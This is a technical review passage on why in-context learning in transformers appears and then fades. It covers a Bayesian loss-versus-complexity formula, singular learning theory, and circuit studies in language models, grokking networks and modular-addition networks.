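$$\eta(N,K)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)-\ln 2\left(C_M(K)^\beta-C_G^\beta\right)$$

The first term measures the evidence from accuracy. $\Delta L$ is $G$'s average loss on the training tasks minus $M$'s. For an ideal learner, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of training steps, $N$. Neural networks learn less from each successive step, and their loss typically falls towards its final value as $A/N^\alpha$. Adding up these diminishing amounts over $N$ steps gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the network needs four times as many steps to double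 the evidence.

The second term penalizes complexity. $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements a predictor (its Kolmogorov complexity), and the learner initially gives each predictor a probability proportional to $2^{-C^\beta}$. Nobody can compute $C$ exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code, along with any stored tasks, using four standard compression programs and took the smallest result. $M$ must include a table of all the training tasks, so $C_M$ grows with $K$.

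The derivation of the first term is loose. Wurgaft and colleagues convert training steps into an effective number of examples by dividing by a predictor's average loss. If each predictor had its own conversion factor, the losses would cancel and the evidence would favour neither predictor. The formula must therefore use the same factor for both predictors. In practice, $\gamma$ is a fitted constant, as are $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

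### When the odds change sign

The switch from $G$ to $M$ happens when $\eta=0$, which gives

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(C_M^\beta-C_G^\beta)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

As an invented example, suppose $G$'s program takes 8,000 bits and each stored task adds 250 bits, so $M$ takes 24,000 bits with 64 tasks. With $\beta=0.3$, the complexity penalty is about 4. If $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma\Delta L=0.04$, the switch comes after $(4/0.04)^2=10{,}000$ steps.

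| Training steps | Evidence for $M$ | Log-odds $\eta$ | Weight on $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 0.03 |
| 2,500 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 22,500 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 40,000 | 8 | 4 | 0.98 |

The network starts with the generalising predictor $G$ because it is simpler, then switches to $M$ because $M$ is more accurate on the training tasks. With very few tasks, $M$'s program is hardly longer than $G$'s and $M$ is much more accurate, so the network switches too early for generalisation to appear.

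With 256 tasks, $M$ takes 72,000 bits and the penalty rises to about 9.6. This change alone would delay the switch to step 57,600. But $\Delta L$ also shrinks as the training tasks cover the space of possible tasks more densely. If it halves, the switch comes after about 230,000 steps, so quadrupling the number of tasks makes the switch take 23 times as long. Most of this increase comes from the slow growth of evidence. With $\alpha=0$, the larger penalty alone would only move the switch from step 100 to step 240.

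$\Delta L$ has much the same role as $\mu_1$, which represents the lasting advantage of CIWL over ICL in the four-vector model. Matching the context drawing exactly to the query made ICL persist in the coopetition experiments. In this account, the exact match would shrink $\Delta L$ and postpone the switch, perhaps indefinitely.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three tasks. In "balls and urns", each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those drawn so far. In linear regression, the network predicts a number $y$ from a vector $x$, given some example pairs. The third task is a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task, in which the query is a distorted copy of an item in the context. In this task $M$ does not use the context, so it corresponds to pure IWL, not CIWL.

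They covered 72 combinations of task, context length, task dimension and feedforward width. For each combination, they trained 11 networks with $K$ between 4 and 4,096, fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 80 percent of the checkpoints, and kept the rest for testing. The formula explained 97 percent of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression, matched their predictions 92 percent of the time for classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for balls and urns. Its weight on $M$ had a correlation of at least 0.98 with a direct measure of whether each network's outputs were closer to $M$ or to $G$.

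The fit is remarkably good for three parameters. When Park and colleagues fitted mixtures to the Markov networks, they needed new mixture weights at every checkpoint. By Wurgaft and colleagues' count, that approach would take over 900 parameters for many of these combinations. However, most of the held-out checkpoints are close to fitted ones, and checkpoints far from the switch are easy to predict.

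The timing of late switches is a harder test. To observe these switches, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. As predicted, the time to the switch grew faster than $K$, but the last two switches departed from the formula because the networks' progress towards memorising had slowed. These runs used a gradually decreasing learning rate because, with a constant rate, the networks tended to level off before they had fully memorised the tasks, which the formula doesn't account for. In regression, decreasing the rate worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to warm up but was much less effective when it took 5,000.

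The complexity measure also needed adjusting. In three of the classification settings, networks memorised small sets of items far more readily than expected from the compressed code. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of $G$'s code by five in those settings, and the fit was then good. The length of a computer program is evidently an imperfect guide to what is simple for a transformer, and they call this a crucial limitation.

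Networks with wider feedforward layers memorised more, and in the fitted formula $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. A smaller $\beta$ lowers the complexity penalty. In the example above, reducing $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 would bring the switch forward from 10,000 steps to about 2,700. Park and colleagues likewise found that bigram inference disappeared at 64 chains when they widened those layers. The formula summarises this effect but doesn't explain it, because it doesn't specify how $\beta$ should depend on width. The formula does need an exponent below 1, however. With $\beta=1$, the same example would take about 77 billion steps, and when Wurgaft and colleagues removed $\beta$ from their fits, the formula penalised memorising much more heavily than the transformers did.

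Generalisation was also transient in the balls-and-urns task. The network for this task only needs to count colours, and it has a single layer, so it can't contain an induction circuit. Explanations that depend on previous-token heads therefore can't cover every case of transience, although circuits in the urn networks could still be competing in some other way.

### From ridge regression to stored tasks

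A few months earlier, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had proposed a similar trade-off in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They measured complexity from the trained network itself rather than from a program that imitates it.

Each of their sequences contains 16 pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a vector of eight numbers and $y=\mathbf t\cdot x$ plus some noise. The hidden vector $\mathbf t$ is the task, and each sequence uses one of $K$ fixed tasks. The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates the task from the context alone:

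$$\hat{\mathbf t}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and outputs so far, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The specialised solution averages the $K$ stored tasks, with weights that decrease exponentially as a task's squared error on the context grows. The two solutions differ most early in a sequence, when, for example, three examples can't determine eight unknown numbers but may be enough to identify one task from a list of 64.

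Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps. When the number of tasks $K$ was between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised. It began to rise after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. With 362 or more tasks, the networks finished close to ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they finished between ridge regression and the specialised solution. None of these runs used a weight penalty, so ICL can fade without the penalty that Nguyen and Reddy needed.

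Carroll and colleagues also followed the networks without choosing the strategies in advance. They recorded the outputs of every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the outputs varied most. The second direction separated ridge regression from the specialised solutions. As $K$ increased, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning away. The first two directions accounted for only 27.5 percent of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce curved paths even from random drift, so Carroll and colleagues trust the curves only because they match the rise and fall in performance on new tasks.

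Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, which describes how a Bayesian learner chooses between regions of a network's weights. After $n$ examples, the log-odds of the specialised solution against ridge regression are approximately

$$n\,(\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{\text{spec}})-(\lambda_{\text{spec}}-\lambda_{\text{ridge}})\log n$$

where $\ell$ is a solution's loss and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, a kind of effective number of parameters. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the simpler solution can lead at first but the more accurate one must win in the end.

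Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by running a noisy form of gradient descent that kept a trained network's weights near their starting point, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. If many weights can change without harming performance, the loss rises little and the solution counts as simple.

For networks that had specialised, the coefficient grew with the number of tasks $K$ and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience began. This fits the explanation well, because with fewer tasks the specialised solution is both simpler and more accurate, so there is no reason for the network to approach ridge regression first. Above 32 tasks, however, the coefficient stopped growing, which surprised Carroll and colleagues and may mean that these networks had memorised their tasks incompletely. If complexity really levels off there, the explanation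 must rely on the shrinking gap in loss alone to account for the turning point moving from about 3,200 steps at 32 tasks to 14,700 at 128. During training, the coefficient jumped around the turning point in some runs, as expected, but in runs with more tasks a general decline obscured any such jump.

The theory also implies that networks should eventually adopt the specialised solution for every finite $K$, yet networks trained on 362 or more tasks kept using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training, but reach no conclusion. Storage alone is unlikely to be the problem, because 362 tasks can be described with fewer than 3,000 numbers. The Markov networks, though, seemed to have difficulty turning stored information into accurate predictions, and that could limit these networks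 too.

Wurgaft and colleagues offer some support for the explanation that training was too short. Their own regression networks with large $K$ kept moving closer to both predictors, but approached the memorising one faster. Networks that seemed to have settled on the general solution might therefore have been switching very slowly to the memorising one.

### Stability, reliable cues and the cost of learning

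Ku and colleagues start from a similar choice in evolutionary biology, between flexible and fixed traits. Water fleas grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals from predators, and otherwise save the energy. This flexibility helps when conditions change and the cues are reliable. When conditions stay the same, evolution tends to fix the trait in the genes. ICL corresponds to the flexible response and IWL to the fixed trait.

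Ku and colleagues defined two quantities that they could vary separately: cue reliability, which is how accurately the context indicates the current task, and environmental stability, which is how little the task changes from one training step to the next. In the Omniglot version, every character has a hidden label of 0 or 1, each context label is correct with a set probability, and each hidden label may flip at every step. After 50,000 steps, they gave the networks inputs for which the context labels and stored labels disagreed.

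As expected, networks relied on stored labels when these were very stable, and on the context when labels changed and cues were reliable. In Omniglot, stability mattered little until the correlation between a character's labels at successive steps exceeded about 0.95, probably because a stored label was often out of date before the network could use it again. With 1,623 characters and 128 sequences per step, each character is the query about once every 13 steps, and a correlation of 0.95 per step falls to about 0.5 over 13 steps.

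With perfectly reliable cues, the networks kept using the context even when the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining ICL may require almost no resources from a transformer, or that the labels are too hard to learn. But their runs covered only 6.4 million sequences, while the longest runs of Singh and colleagues covered 1.6 billion, so it's too early to call ICL the asymptotic strategy here.

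In the second task, the network sees ten points from a sine wave and predicts another, while the wave's height and phase both drift during training. At medium stability, the network reversed the usual order by first relying on a wave stored in its weights and only later learning to use the context. Under the task's update rule, medium stability also narrows the range of waves to about a third of its full spread, so a single average wave is already a decent guess. The network can learn that guess quickly, whereas in-context learning requires a regression on the context.

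To predict which strategy comes first, Ku and colleagues measure the cost of learning as a codelength:

$$\text{cost}=-\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid x_t;\theta_{t-1})$$

Each term is the loss on a fresh example, given the weights $\theta_{t-1}$ that the network had before learning from it. A strategy that the network learns quickly accumulates little loss. Each strategy's total loss was measured on data that made the other strategy useless. ICL had the lower total for Omniglot and IWL had the lower total for sine waves, and in each case the network began with the strategy that had the lower total. The total also depends on the final loss, so in long runs a quickly learned but inaccurate strategy could still have a high total.

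The best evidence that cost determines the order comes from cutting the Omniglot vocabulary, which makes the labels easier to memorise and leaves the matching rule unchanged. Networks then began with IWL. With 100 characters, the preference for ICL started below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The later move to ICL is harder to interpret because labels in that experiment changed about once every 2,000 steps, while the learning rate fell throughout training. Late in a run, the network may have been too slow to correct outdated labels, which would have favoured ICL regardless of its cost.

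### Making stored information more expensive

If memorising replaces in-context learning (ICL) because its accuracy eventually outweighs its complexity, penalising complexity more heavily should help ICL last. In 2023, Singh and colleagues tried this with L2 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. They had noticed that transience is the reverse of grokking, in which a network moves from memorised answers to a general rule after long training. Regularisation was thought to encourage grokking.

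Stronger penalties reduced the decline of ICL, at least up to a point, and in some runs seemed to eliminate it. In those runs, accuracy on the IWL test rose and fell instead. Storing labels for 1,600 characters may well require larger weights than a single matching rule does, but the experiment did not measure this.

However, L2 regularisation penalises the attention weights that ICL needs as well as the weights that store information. Nguyen and Reddy note that a strong enough penalty on the attention weights can interfere with learning ICL.

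Anand and colleagues targeted the stored information more directly. They distinguish conditional ICL, which works with familiar words, from structural ICL, which works even when a word's embedding (the vector that represents it) is random. In their artificial language, each sentence contains a noun, an adjective and a linking word like "is". The network has to identify whether a query word is the noun or the adjective and complete a pattern accordingly. It can do this by using the word order or by memorising each word's type. Ten percent of the words can be either a noun or an adjective, and no in-context solution emerged without this ambiguity.

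Under ordinary training, structural ICL appeared early and then faded for every distribution of word frequencies tested, and L2 regularisation did not preserve it. Conditional ICL usually survived to some degree. A network can therefore keep using context but lose the ability to do so for words it has never encountered.

Anand and colleagues then applied active forgetting, an existing method that repeatedly resets the embeddings during training. Each reset erases what the network has stored about a word in its embedding but leaves rules in the later layers intact. With this method, structural ICL persisted and the preference for IWL disappeared. In a variant called temporary forgetting, the resets stop after a chosen number of steps. Networks trained this way classified never-seen words almost perfectly. With suitable settings, found by a systematic search, they used stored information for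 common words and context for rare ones. As a proof of concept, a related procedure also produced structural ICL in the language model GPT-2 on a simple logical task.

In Ku and colleagues' terms, the resets make the network's own memory an unstable environment. The resets are harder to fit into Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, because a reset changes neither the length of the memorising program nor its accuracy once learned. Temporary forgetting is even harder to fit, because forgetting earlier in training changes the network's final strategy even when the data are the same, and the formula has no term for a network's history.

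### Why does ICL form faster when CIWL is available?

In the coopetition experiments, ICL formed quickly on the standard data but stalled when Singh and colleagues made CIWL impossible by reshuffling the labels. The trade-off between loss and complexity, as it stands, does not explain this delay.

While stalled, the network was guessing between the two labels in the context. Guessing has the same loss on both kinds of data, accurate copying has a loss near zero on both, and the copying rule is equally complex for both. Evidence in favour of ICL over guessing should therefore build up at the same rate on both, and ICL should appear at about the same time. Refitting $\gamma$ or $\beta$ to each kind of data could reproduce the delay without explaining it.

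For a Bayesian learner, adding a rival strategy can only lower the probability of the existing ones, so adding CIWL as a third option makes ICL less probable. Suppose the learner favours ICL over guessing by 3 to 1, so that ICL has a probability of 0.75. If CIWL enters with the same weight as ICL, the probability of ICL drops to $3/7$, or about 0.43.

Learning cost doesn't explain the order any better if one measures it for each strategy separately, as Ku and colleagues do. On data that only ICL could solve, the coopetition network was still close to its plateau after about 60 million sequences, whereas on data that only CIWL could solve, it learned CIWL within about 25 million. CIWL therefore seems to have the lower learning cost. Nobody has calculated codelengths for this network, but the difference is large enough to make the ranking fairly clear. If learning cost determined the order,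 the network would have learned CIWL first, but on the standard data it learned ICL first.

One could repair the trade-off by counting shared parts only once. If a network already has CIWL's machinery for matching and copying, ICL needs only a short addition, the previous-token heads. This would explain why ICL formed quickly on top of a transplanted CIWL layer, but not why the shared machinery develops sooner when CIWL is possible. A Bayesian learner weighs complete solutions, whereas gradient descent has to build them one part at a time and stalls when each part is useless without the others. The local learning coefficient is estimated from the network's own weights, but it has the same limitation because it describes the loss landscape around a finished solution, not how training reaches it.

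This is a gap in Wurgaft and colleagues' account more than a failed prediction. They apply their formula only once a mixture of the two predictors already describes the network well, so it doesn't cover training while the circuits are forming. Any explanation of how CIWL helps ICL has to include the order in which gradient descent can build the parts.

### Where the two kinds of account conflict

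For the most part, the two kinds of account explain different things. The trade-off predicts which strategy a network will use from the number of tasks, the network's width and the training time, even for tasks whose circuits nobody has traced. Circuit experiments explain what physically changes in the network, why blocking one kind of attention prevents ICL, and why a layer from one strategy can serve another. Wurgaft and colleagues say they don't explain how training carries out the trade-off, and they expect studies of circuits and gradients to explain it.

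The explanations conflict over learning speed. When Gibson and colleagues scaled down the gradient on previous-state attention in their Markov networks, bigram inference needed roughly twice as many chains to appear. The change affected neither the accuracy nor the program length of any strategy. It also left the loss unchanged at every setting of the weights, so it could not have altered the local learning coefficients. Accuracy and complexity are therefore not enough to determine which strategy appears.

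Near the thresholds in that study and in Nguyen and Reddy's, networks that differed only in their random seed split into two groups, one for each strategy. The formula doesn't capture this split, because it gives all of them the same intermediate mixture. Wurgaft and colleagues trained one network for each value of $K$ in a given setting, so they could not have observed such a split.

The accounts also make different predictions for very diverse data. In both versions of the trade-off, memorising eventually becomes the preferred solution for any finite number of tasks $K$, as long as it is slightly more accurate. If capacity is the limit, as Gibson and colleagues proposed for the Markov networks, this never happens above a certain number of tasks. Longer training may never settle the question, so it might be better to start from the specialised solution. Experimenters could train one of Carroll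 and colleagues' networks to imitate that solution for 362 or more tasks, and then return the network to the ordinary data. If it couldn't learn to imitate the solution accurately, capacity would be the likely obstacle. If it could, and then kept the solution on the ordinary data, the original networks had enough capacity to memorise the tasks but didn't learn to do so in training.

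## Evidence from language models and other tasks

Most of the strategies examined so far come from networks trained on a single artificial task. Even the 12-layer network in which matched drawings preserved ICL had only learned to label characters. Language models learn many tasks from the same text, and researchers have found only some elements of the coopetition pattern in them. The full pattern consists of transience, shared parts, competition and causal help. Two strategies compete if weakening one makes the other stronger or makes it form earlier, and one helps the other if removing it makes the other form later or not at all. Researchers can detect transience in checkpoints from an ordinary training run, and shared parts by running ablations on those checkpoints, but they have to change the training to test for competition or help.

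### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

To complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a language model has to infer that the task is to name opposites and then produce "dry", which it can't copy because the word isn't in the prompt. Certain attention heads produce a compact representation of the task, known as a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform the task even when that prompt contains no useful examples.

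In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To compute each head's induction score, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how strongly the head attended to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. To compute its function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

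The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the rest. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed in place.

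Yin and Steinhardt tracked the heads through training using eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia language models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

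Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that induction helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention has become more varied. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy, which is hard to explain if induction is an essential part of what they do.

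The results show transience in individual heads but not in induction as a whole, since the average score of the top induction heads levelled off or declined only slightly. They also suggest that the two mechanisms can use the same head at different times. However, a head's induction score also depends on the output of previous-token heads. In the Omniglot network, the layer-2 heads stopped performing ICL mostly because their inputs changed. Swapping layers between checkpoints could show whether changed inputs also explain the transience here.

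The attention patterns of function-vector heads are also consistent with either explanation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the most influential heads attend mainly to the answers in a prompt's examples, much as induction heads would, but that several of them showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. A head could therefore continue to act much like an induction head on real prompts while its induction score fell.

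### Training a language model with less copying

Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to find out whether function-vector heads depend on them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to this experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings, but excluded tokens that an induction head could predict from the loss. If a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the context, its second token was excluded. This removed 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

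By the end of training, a model trained with tokens excluded to reduce the reward for copying was 66 percent less accurate at continuing repeated random sequences than a normally trained model. A control run excluded the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on this task was 93.5 percent for the control, 93.7 percent for the normally trained model, and 13.3 percent for the model rewarded less for copying. The drop therefore came from the choice of excluded tokens.

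Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as translating words. They used both ordinary prompts and prompts whose examples never contained the right answer.

| Prompts | Ordinary training | Training with less copying |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

On prompts without the right answer, both models began to improve at about the same point in training. Both also developed function-vector heads. This is good evidence that a language model doesn't need the usual sudden growth of induction heads before it can learn these tasks.

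This experiment doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from induction heads. The altered training produced fewer and weaker ones, but some remained, and these might have been enough. The runs also ended at step 19,900, not long after Yin and Steinhardt first saw function-vector scores rise, so they would not show any effect on the later conversion of heads. The main comparison used one random seed for each kind of training, although Şahin and colleagues report similar trends in a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters.

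A model with a strong tendency to copy will often repeat an answer from the prompt even if it could have found the right one. The higher score on prompts without the answer could therefore come from the two abilities competing for control of the output, without either slowing the other's development.

In the coopetition experiments, blocking ICL barely affected CIWL's development, and the later strategy helped the earlier one develop. Şahin and colleagues' result resembles the first finding but doesn't address the second. To test the second in a language model, researchers would have to suppress function-vector heads and check whether induction heads formed later than usual. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this kind of help causally in a pre-trained language model.

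### Task recognition and task learning

In an earlier study, *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for competition between two abilities by measuring only accuracy. A model can use these abilities when a prompt contains examples. In task recognition, the examples only help the model identify a familiar task, which it then solves from stored knowledge. In task learning, the model uses the examples to work out how inputs relate to labels. This distinction is similar to the one between retrieval and inference in the Markov experiments.

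Wang and colleagues measured recognition by giving the examples random labels from the task's usual set, such as "positive" and "negative", which reveal the kind of task but not the right answers. They measured learning by replacing the usual labels with arbitrary symbols, so that stored knowledge about the labels didn't help. They tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on 16 datasets, using 16 evenly spaced checkpoints plus the final one.

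They counted competition whenever one accuracy rose and the other fell between neighbouring checkpoints, if both changed by more than one percentage point. The intensity of the competition was

$$C=\frac{\text{loss in the ability that declined}}{\text{gain in the ability that improved}}$$

If recognition rises by four points while learning falls by two, the intensity is 0.5. Every model showed some competition by this measure, and some models showed it more than half the time. Models with a higher average intensity tended to have lower ICL accuracy at the end of training, with a correlation of −0.591.

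These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Two accuracies that fluctuated independently would move in opposite directions about half the time, or somewhat less once small changes are excluded. The correlation is based on at most 11 models, and with 11 it would have to be stronger than about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Model size could also explain some of the correlation, because larger models tend to be better at ICL, and within the Pythia family average intensity generally fell as size increased.

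Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough neurons to use separate ones for each ability. This fits the idea, proposed for ICL and IWL in 2023, that strategies compete for limited space, but the results don't establish competition, and Wang and colleagues did not trace any circuits. They also provide no evidence about whether the abilities share parts or whether one helps cause the other. The results don't show a lasting loss of either ability, since the accuracies fluctuated throughout training.

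### An agreement circuit that moves between layers

The clearest case of one circuit replacing another in a language model involves grammar. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with eight heads each, chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The model learned to do this early in training, and was 99.0 percent accurate at step 2,000 and 94.8 percent accurate at the end. The components responsible changed a great deal despite little change in the model's behaviour.

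The experimenters measured the model's preference for the right verb, $G$, as the logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. For each component they then calculated

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{average}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swap}}}{G-G_{\text{other}}}$$

$G_{\text{average}}$ is the preference when the component's output is replaced by its average. $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the preference when the output is replaced by the component's output on the same sentence with a plural subject made singular, or the reverse. $G_{\text{other}}$ is the preference when the model processes that other sentence in full. At the end of training, $G$ was 3.48. Replacing the output of head 7 in layer 13 with its average lowered $G$ to 1.15, so the head's necessity was 67 percent.

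The table gives the smaller of the two measures for the three most important heads.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The neurons that feed these heads also changed. At step 2,000, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position to account for at least half of the effect on both measures. At step 18,000, it took only 21, and 18 of those were still in the set of 31 at the end.

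Yao and colleagues tested which head a neuron acted through by changing the neuron's activation, then repeating the change while blocking its effect through a particular head. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early on, most of the important neurons acted through head 7 in layer 15. Many then acted through both this head and the one in layer 13, and by the end most acted through the layer 13 head.

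This is good evidence that the layer-15 route is transient and that the two routes share parts. It is better evidence of sharing than the changing scores of function-vector heads, because the experimenters traced the neurons' effects through each head. But the routes may not be different strategies, since both lead to the same choice of verb and nobody has found sentences for which they would lead to different verbs.

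The results don't show why the layer-13 head takes over. It may deliver the subject's number before layer 15 acts, leaving the layer-15 head with less error to reduce. The routes would then compete through their shared error, even without a conflict over the same parts of the network. In the smaller Pythia-410m, the leading head changed in six of ten runs. It moved to an earlier layer in three of the six but to a later layer in two, so early delivery can't be the whole explanation. Two of the six runs also had sudden jumps in their loss.

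Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for the smaller one, but none of their experiments changed the training to test this.

### Suppressing grammatical attention during training

There is stronger causal evidence for competition in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied attention heads that attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. These heads emerge within a short period, and accuracy on a test of English grammar improves sharply soon afterwards.

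Chen and colleagues trained BERT with an added term in its loss:

$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j)$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss on missing words, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ discourages attention between grammatically related words, and a negative one encourages it.

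When Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention throughout training, the model did not develop its usual grammatical abilities. But its loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training, and for a while was lower than the ordinary model's. They conclude that another useful strategy developed sooner because it was no longer competing with grammatical attention.

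They then suppressed grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps. At 100,000 steps, this model performed better than one trained normally, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When they kept suppressing grammatical attention after the alternative strategy had appeared, the model got worse and grammatical attention took a long time to recover. The order in which strategies develop can therefore have lasting effects in a language model.

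The experiment supports competition because changing one mechanism made another appear earlier. But Chen and colleagues identify the alternative strategy mainly by its effect on the loss, so it isn't clear which components it uses or whether it later fades. The penalty also affects all attention between grammatically related words, whatever that attention does. The experiment does show that later grammatical ability depends on grammatical attention, but this is a more ordinary dependence, like that of an induction head on a previous-token head, and doesn't show that one competing strategy helps another.

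### Sparse and dense subnetworks in grokking

In grokking, the reverse of transient ICL, the temporary strategy is usually memorisation, and the general solution arrives late and often suddenly.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of a parity task. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network has to learn. To find which neurons mattered at each point in training, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed.

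Before the network generalised, its predictions depended on a large set of neurons. Afterwards, six neurons could reproduce its predictions in three of the five runs, and eight could in the other two. The weights of these neurons had started to grow rapidly shortly before generalisation, while the weights of most other neurons decayed. After the transition, the remaining neurons on their own matched the full network's predictions less and less well.

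The large memorising subnetwork is a transient mechanism, and Merrill and colleagues describe it as largely separate from the small one. If so, the case is closer to Nguyen and Reddy's independent circuits than to coopetition. Merrill and colleagues call the relationship competition, but they only observed the two subnetworks and did not block one to see how the other developed.

The loss function offers a simpler explanation for some of the decay. For a correct answer $y$ and an output $f(x)$, the loss on an example is

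$$\max\left(0,\;1-y\,f(x)\right)$$

The loss on an example falls to exactly zero once the answer is right by a sufficient margin. While every example meets the margin, only the penalty on large weights acts on the network. Neurons that aren't needed to maintain the margins therefore shrink even without competition from another circuit. The penalty has a similar role in Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model.

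### Competing frequencies in modular addition

A year later, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied competition between many similar solutions. Their network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Networks commonly solve this task by arranging the numbers in circles, like hours on a clock. A circle of frequency $k$ places the number $t$ at

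$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi kt}{59},\;\sin\frac{2\pi kt}{59}\right)$$

so there are 29 possible circles, each of which visits the numbers in a different order. The random initial weights contain traces of all of them, but usually only three to five remain after training.

Ding and colleagues found that frequencies with a stronger initial signal, their term for a frequency's strength, were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between signal and survival rate. A frequency nearly always survived when they artificially made it much stronger than the others, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker. More circles survived in networks with more dimensions for representing each number, as expected if the circles compete for space.

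To describe the interactions, Ding and colleagues first tried equations from ecology. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the numbers of prey, $x$, and predators, $y$, change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y$$

They extended these equations to all the frequencies, with a term for every pair. The result fitted the rates of change almost perfectly but had so many adjustable coefficients that it couldn't reproduce whole trajectories. A linear equation worked better:

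$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j A_{ij}x_j+b_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal of frequency $i$. A negative $A_{ij}$ means frequency $i$ grows more slowly when frequency $j$ is strong, and a positive one means it grows faster. Ding and colleagues found both negative and positive coefficients, which they interpret as competition and collaboration, respectively. The fit remained good when they forced most of the coefficients to zero.

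The equation is a useful summary, but its coefficients don't establish cause and effect. Two frequencies could grow together because both respond to the same change in the rest of the network. The equation also can't hold in general. Because it is linear, a strong rival keeps pushing $x_i$ down even at zero, although a signal can't be negative. The ecological version avoids this problem because predators have no further effect once the prey are gone. Ding and colleagues fitted the equation only to the first 1,000 steps, because after that the weight penalty largely determined how the signals changed.

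They also describe circles as cooperating because a trained network needed three of them to get its loss close to zero. This shows that the finished solution combines several circles, but it doesn't show that one circle helps another to form. In fact, when they erased every circle except the two eventual winners from the initial weights, the network learned the task with just those two, and faster than usual.

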